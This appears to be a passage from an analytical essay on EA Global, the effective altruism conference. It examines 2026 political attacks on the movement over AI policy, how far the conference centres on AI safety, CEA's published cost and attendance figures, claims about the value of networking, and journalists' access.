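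The argument works better for careers than for donations, because a graduate can take only one job at a time. Kinstler described how 80,000 Hours had moved health care in poor countries down its list and put AI near the top. This helped drive away Ben Chugg, a mathematics graduate who had come to the movement through his interest in global poverty. He objected that longtermists were starting to "pull numbers out of hats" and compare them with saving living children from malaria. Matthews had made a similar objection in 2015. In July 2023 the Washington Post also covered recruitment, in an article by Nitasha Tiku. *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023), a forum post, notes that Tiku used Stanford as her main example and that the subtitle described a "billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students "to fight killer AI". The article covered the campus groups and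 fellowships that bring people into the field, not the conference.

McBain also noted critics' point that donors with money in technology could gain from shaping the debate on how governments regulate AI. Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest funders of the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. McBain quoted a forum member who, when asked what the movement had achieved, replied with a crying emoji that it had helped found all three leading AI companies.

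### From conference spending to political influence

The same suspicion soon appeared in coverage of Washington. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) drew attention to an October 2023 Politico investigation into a network of billionaire-backed AI advisers there. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, critics worried that the movement's technology donors wanted safety rules that would protect the leading AI companies from competition. The article also gives a more innocent explanation, that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many companies.

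By September 2026 the accusers included the US government. After several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, the Defense Department replied on X with "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, placed organisations linked to the movement in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. The administration argued that such rules would let China win the AI race, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

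A memo then began to circulate in the White House. It accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who had built the network, although he says he isn't an effective altruist. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, omits this and calls it a White House memo. Curi and Caputo also found critics among Democrats, including a donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs "crazy".

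Conference venues and nap rooms were no longer a major part of the criticism. Administration officials accused effective altruists of holding back useful AI, nearly the opposite of Gebru's complaint that they were speeding up dangerous AI. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. If that was the aim, the attacks had a weakness, because far more people worried about AI than the movement could have recruited. In a poll Nolan and Forlini cited, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

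Critics on the left kept the focus on wealth. In the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) described the movement's "blood feud" with the White House, under a subtitle that accused the Silicon Valley elite of using effective altruism to justify hoarding wealth. Torres, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. If it does, reporters may soon raise the same questions about the new donors that they raised about earlier ones in 2022.

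Peter Singer answered the administration on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He wrote that donors following the advice of evaluators such as GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, while the administration attacking them had cut foreign aid. He said that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and that recent break-ins by AI agents had proved them right. He also said that he was not an "AI doomer" and believed that AI could go well.

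The charity figures are a good reply to the line about shrimp and families, at least for readers who care about families abroad. They don't answer Sacks, whose complaint was about regulation. Singer partly supported that complaint, perhaps unintentionally, by crediting effective altruists with inspiring the leaders of AI companies to call for slower development. He and Sacks agree that the movement influences AI policy but disagree about whether that is good.

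## The Centre for Effective Altruism's replies and the evidence on attendance and cost

Much of the argument about EA Global is over values, but to what extent it is an AI safety conference and whether it is lavish are factual questions. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has published detailed figures on cost, but the figures on AI are much more limited.

### How much of it is about AI

Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, said in an AFP report that eNCA carried in November 2026 that AI safety currently got the most emphasis, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years.

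The causes that get the most attention at a conference can easily differ from those that get the most money. Suppose a donor gives $90 million for malaria nets and $10 million for AI safety research. Most of the $90 million buys nets, and the people who deliver them have little reason to attend an effective altruism conference. The $10 million mostly pays salaries. At $200,000 a researcher, it employs 50 people, all of whom might go to EA Global to find collaborators or their next job. Most attendees could then work on AI, even though global health received nine times as much money. So when journalists call EA Global an AI conference, it matters whether they mean attendees' jobs, the problems attendees think most important, the sessions on the programme or the movement's spending.

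The older spending figures support Robinson. In 2021, Open Philanthropy granted more to global health and development than to all longtermist work, of which AI safety was only a part. But that is one funder in one year, and global health's share of the movement's money was falling. Robinson gave AFP no current figures. Two weeks after AFP's report, Jacob Davis complained in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists instead of distant strangers. Both men could be right, since global health could still get the most money while a growing share goes to the movement's own organisations.

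The most useful figure on what attendees work on comes from a reader's comment on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a forum discussion. The commenter, who felt able to help only people in global health, had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth applying. The organisers estimated that about 10% of attendees would be focused on global health and development, and planned to give the subject about 15% of the content. An attendance of 10% is low for the cause that supposedly gets the most money. However, the other 90% included people working on animal welfare, pandemics and the movement itself as well as AI, and the figure was a forecast for one event.

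The commenter had applied only after getting this answer, which suggests how the imbalance could sustain itself. If people in global health expect a conference about AI, fewer of them apply, and the next conference focuses more on AI.

Attendees can support AI safety without working on it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the October 2026 conference in New York, told AFP he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause. He now thought he had been "totally wrong", and that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the problem very seriously. A survey of priorities would count Brandes as a supporter of AI safety, but a tally of people working on it would not include him. The movement's surveys don't show how common such views are at EA Global, because they sample effective altruists in general.

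The programme has varied between conferences. CEA devoted the February 2024 Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to *Review of EA Global*, 820 people attended, and one complaint was that the event focused too much on AI compared with the other risks. A reader asked whether CEA had considered running an AI safety event without the EA label.

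The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) dropped the theme for the 2025 Bay Area conference and promised content from across the movement's causes. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* gives two reasons. CEA had committed itself to a "principles-first" approach, which means building the movement around its general method instead of a particular cause, and a large majority of the 2024 attendees said they would have come without the theme. But if mostly the same people come either way, a broader programme doesn't by itself attract a more varied audience.

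A reporter's impression of the London conference of June 2025 would have depended heavily on which sessions they attended. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), by Robert Harling, who leads EA Global, describes a panel on insect farming, a talk on early results from a model of digital consciousness, and an appearance by the development economist Rachel Glennerster. It also describes the full closing session, where more than 400 people, some of them standing, heard MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss effective altruism's relationship to AI safety. The "big tent" reply of 2015 accused Matthews of writing mostly about one panel, and a reporter who covered only the closing session could make the same mistake. But the organisers chose that subject for the closing session, and it drew a large audience.

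MIT FutureTech (2026), a lab that studies AI, gave a similarly mixed account of the London conference in May 2026. It listed meetings with people from the World Bank, the philanthropic adviser Longview, the research group Epoch and the British government's AI institute, and reported excitement about its work from people in AI economics and AI safety. Given its field, the lab would naturally have sought out people who work on AI.

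AI probably dominates the conversations at EA Global, as Robinson more or less concedes, but the evidence is too patchy to estimate what percentage of them are about AI.

### What the conference costs

EA Global was expensive in 2022 and 2023. In August 2023 Eli Nathan, who managed it at the time, reported that each conference had cost $2 million to $3.6 million, or about $1,500 to $2,500 per person. The 2022 San Francisco conference was the most expensive. These figures leave out staff salaries, software and office space, which would add about a quarter to the cost.

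Nathan also broke down the £1.95 million cost of the 2023 London event. About 1,500 people attended, so it cost roughly £1,300 per person, or £1,600 with the extra 25%. The venue and catering made up almost two-thirds of the total, with catering alone costing nearly £500 per person. Travel grants were £110,000, less than 6% of the total.

Nathan said catering cost nearly £500 per person because few venues can take 1,500 people (he knew of four suitable ones in the Bay Area), and most of them require clients to use their caterers, set a minimum spend and mark everything up. For the Boston conference that autumn, the venue was charging $65 for dinner and $8 for a tea bag and a cup of hot water. Audiovisual companies charged $1,000 for a week's rental of one laptop. CEA had passed over the Ritz-Carlton in San Francisco because it would have cost more than other hotels nearby.

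An $8 tea bag is overpriced rather than luxurious, which answers the suspicion that organisers were treating themselves but doesn't show that they had to spend so much. CEA chose to hold very large conferences in some of the world's most expensive cities and to serve five or six meals at each. It dropped dinner at the 2023 Bay Area conference, which Nathan thought made the event a bit worse, "but not massively so". He also regretted not thinking harder about Boston, the only 2023 venue CEA had booked after the FTX collapse.

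The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had already announced cuts by late December 2022, in *Update on spending for CEA-run events*. Until then it had funded travel to any conference that accepted the applicant, and it had recently tried paying its "volunteers". CEA warned of fewer meals, stricter travel grants and higher ticket prices for people with higher incomes. It attributed the cuts to Open Philanthropy having less money, partly because the stock market had fallen, and to more projects competing for grants. The update didn't mention FTX, though one commenter brought up its loss.

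The savings were substantial, according to figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism:

| EA Global | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per attendee | about $2,000 | about $1,600 |
| Total paid by attendees | about $282,000 | about $675,000 |
| Share of costs this covered | 4.7% | 16% |
| Average cost after these payments | about $1,900 | about $1,300 |

If $675,000 was 16% of the costs, the 2024 conferences cost about $4.2 million, compared with about $6 million the year before. Attendance in 2024 was 2,870, so the cost per person was about $1,470. That is a little under CEA's average, perhaps because CEA averaged the per-person costs of the three conferences without weighting them by attendance. The most striking cut was in London, where CEA spent $1.7 million on the venue and catering in 2023 and $800,000 in 2024. Attendance there fell only slightly, so this spending dropped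 from about $1,130 per person to $570.

By June 2025, the cost of EA Global London had fallen to about $850 per attendee after ticket income. The conference drew 1,596 people, the most at any EA Global up to then. EA Global suggested that attendees contribute £400, whereas Nathan had described a $200 ticket for a place that cost CEA $1,500. CEA as a whole spent $21.8 million on its operations in 2025, less than the $28 million annual budget in TIME's profile, though the two totals may not cover the same projects. It would have been reasonable for a journalist to call the 2022 San Francisco conference extravagant, but the same claim about London in 2025 would need newer evidence.

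Some of the savings shift costs to attendees. Readers of the 2022 notice worried that smaller travel grants would make the conference less diverse, and suggested protecting people from poorer countries. One commenter pointed out that CEA had accepted several Australians only 30 to 40 days before a conference in 2022, when flights were already expensive. CEA has since moved to a single application for all of a year's conferences, and Harling reported that people used about 98% of the travel support CEA approved for London in 2025, up from 70–75% in the past. For 2026 EA Global offered "limited support" to those who couldn't otherwise attend. Flights may be a bigger problem for students than the ticket. EA Cambridge's *EA Cam goes to San Fran*, an invitation to members going to the 2026 conference, put flights at about £600.

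### What the meetings are worth

CEA defends the expense by arguing that the conference brings together people who go on to do valuable work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Attendees in 2024 reported about 27,000 new connections, defined as people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. At a cost of $4.2 million, that is about $160 per connection. Attendees also rated the weekend as around six times as valuable as what they might otherwise have done with the time.

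The Centre for Effective Altruism also cites individual cases from its conferences. A law professor met a state legislator at the 2024 Bay Area conference, and they began working on an AI liability bill. In London that year, someone from a farmed-animal organisation met a donor who gave it about $35,000, and thought there was only a 5% chance they would have met otherwise. The Centre also reports that after the Shrimp Welfare Project appeared on a panel in London in 2022, the host of an 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed its staff, and the project started to attract much more attention.

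CEA picked these positive stories from surveys that only 5–10% of attendees answer. The ratings have a higher response rate. In London in 2025, 523 people, about a third of attendees, gave an average of 9.07 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend EA Global to a friend, though people who enjoyed themselves may be more likely to reply. The bigger problem is that attendees were comparing the conference with other uses of their own weekend, after paying a fraction of what it cost. Someone can truthfully say that the weekend was worth six ordinary ones, but spending the $1,600 on malaria nets might still have done more good.

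CEA's cheaper events make the ratings look weaker still. The regional EAGx conferences cost about $580 per person in 2024 after ticket income, less than half as much as EA Global, and scored slightly higher (8.9 against 8.8). When a reader pointed this out, CEA replied that large venues in major American and British cities cost more per person. That explains the higher cost but doesn't justify it. Nathan made a better argument, that the people best able to offer advice, jobs and funding are much less likely to travel to a conference outside the main hubs.

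One reader of Nathan's post proposed spending $2,000, the cost of a single attendee, on an evening at a London pub. That would be $20 each for 100 guests, who the reader thought would surely get more than 1% of the benefit. Another reader objected that a pub night has a tenth of the people and a tenth of the time. If connections grow with the square of attendance, the pub produces a thousandth of the networking for a thousandth of the money, which is the same value per dollar. A third pointed out that the number of half-hour slots in a day limits how many meetings anyone can hold, however many people come. If that's right, connections grow roughly in line with attendance, and the pub gives a hundredth of the networking for a thousandth of the price, which is ten times better value.

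The pub is the better option only if all connections are equally valuable, and CEA doesn't think they are. Nathan said that if CEA cared purely about connections per dollar, it might run only virtual conferences. But he thought people were much less likely to change careers because of a virtual conference than an in-person one, and that career changes, weighted by how much good they did, were the right thing to aim for. When a reader asked how EA Global compared with 80,000 Hours on that measure, he said CEA didn't measure this. It mostly tracked connections, attendance and how valuable people found the event. In early 2026, Rory Fenton, CEA's new head of strategy, still called measuring career changes and donations a top priority.

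Pledges to donate are easier to count than jobs or collaborations. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that 41 people took the Giving What We Can pledge at the New York conference in October 2025 and 37 took a trial version. Together they made up 8% of attendees, which implies that about 975 people attended. Giving What We Can estimates that a full pledge leads to $15,000 of extra effective giving over a lifetime and counts a trial as a tenth of one, so these pledges would be worth about $670,000. At London's cost per head, a conference of that size would cost about $830,000. The value of the pledges alone would therefore equal most of the conference's cost.

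That is more persuasive than a rating out of ten, but it depends on the $15,000 estimate, and New York may well have cost more than London. Some of these people would have pledged anyway, and CEA says it hasn't yet tried to estimate how much of the credit is its own.

### Letting reporters in

*Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists*, written by an attendee, reports that for the 2023 Bay Area conference CEA accepted a journalist who had at times written critically about effective altruism and individual effective altruists. It deliberately doesn't name the journalist, who had done nothing wrong.

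The author was torn about admitting critical journalists to EA Global. Admitting only friendly reporters would be "at best ethically problematic", and it seemed hypocritical to complain about ill-informed criticism and then object when a critic wanted to learn more. But people come to EA Global partly to see friends. The author imagined someone being open about their bisexuality at an after-party and then getting questions about it from a national newspaper's fact-checker. Someone at CEA had told the author that all attending journalists agreed to treat everything as off the record by default. The author didn't think this was enough unless attendees and speakers also knew that a journalist was coming.

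Telling them would have been easy and fair to everyone, including the journalist. The off-the-record rule may also help explain why the critical articles contain so much about manor houses and funders and so little about what people said at the conference. A reporter who agreed to the rule could watch everything but had to go back for permission to quote almost any of it.

CEA has seldom published replies to individual articles. Its staff usually commented within the articles themselves, as Julia Wise did in TIME's coverage of the harassment allegations. The "big tent" reply responded to Matthews directly, but its two authors spoke only for themselves. None of CEA's posts on the cost of its conferences mentions a press article. Nathan wrote his partly because community members had asked for it and partly because ticket prices were about to rise.

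Staffing may be one reason. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and wanted seven by the end of the year, but after five hires and three departures it had three. Some candidates were nervous about the damage to the movement's reputation. Media relations were among the team's lower priorities that year. Even so, Harling was pleased to be taking the conference to New York, "the media capital of the world", and Robinson recalled a journalist who had wanted to write that effective altruism wasn't dead but lacked the data to show it. CEA can now supply some data, as its *CEA is growing again* reports that 2,943 different people attended EA Global in 2025, up from 2,294 in 2024.

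Robinson spoke more openly in 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking the movement. He told AFP that effective altruists' ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that CEA could explain them better now that people were curious. "We're on an up right now," he said, citing attendance at the New York conference that October, but AFP gave no figure.

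Besides Brandes, AFP quoted another attendee, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit. He described the movement as based on values, not identity, and said people could interpret those values differently and should embrace the differences. According to AFP, he and many others at the conference rejected the idea that effective altruists all think alike. Both men were sympathetic to the movement, and AFP quoted no attendee who thought AI had taken up too much of the weekend.
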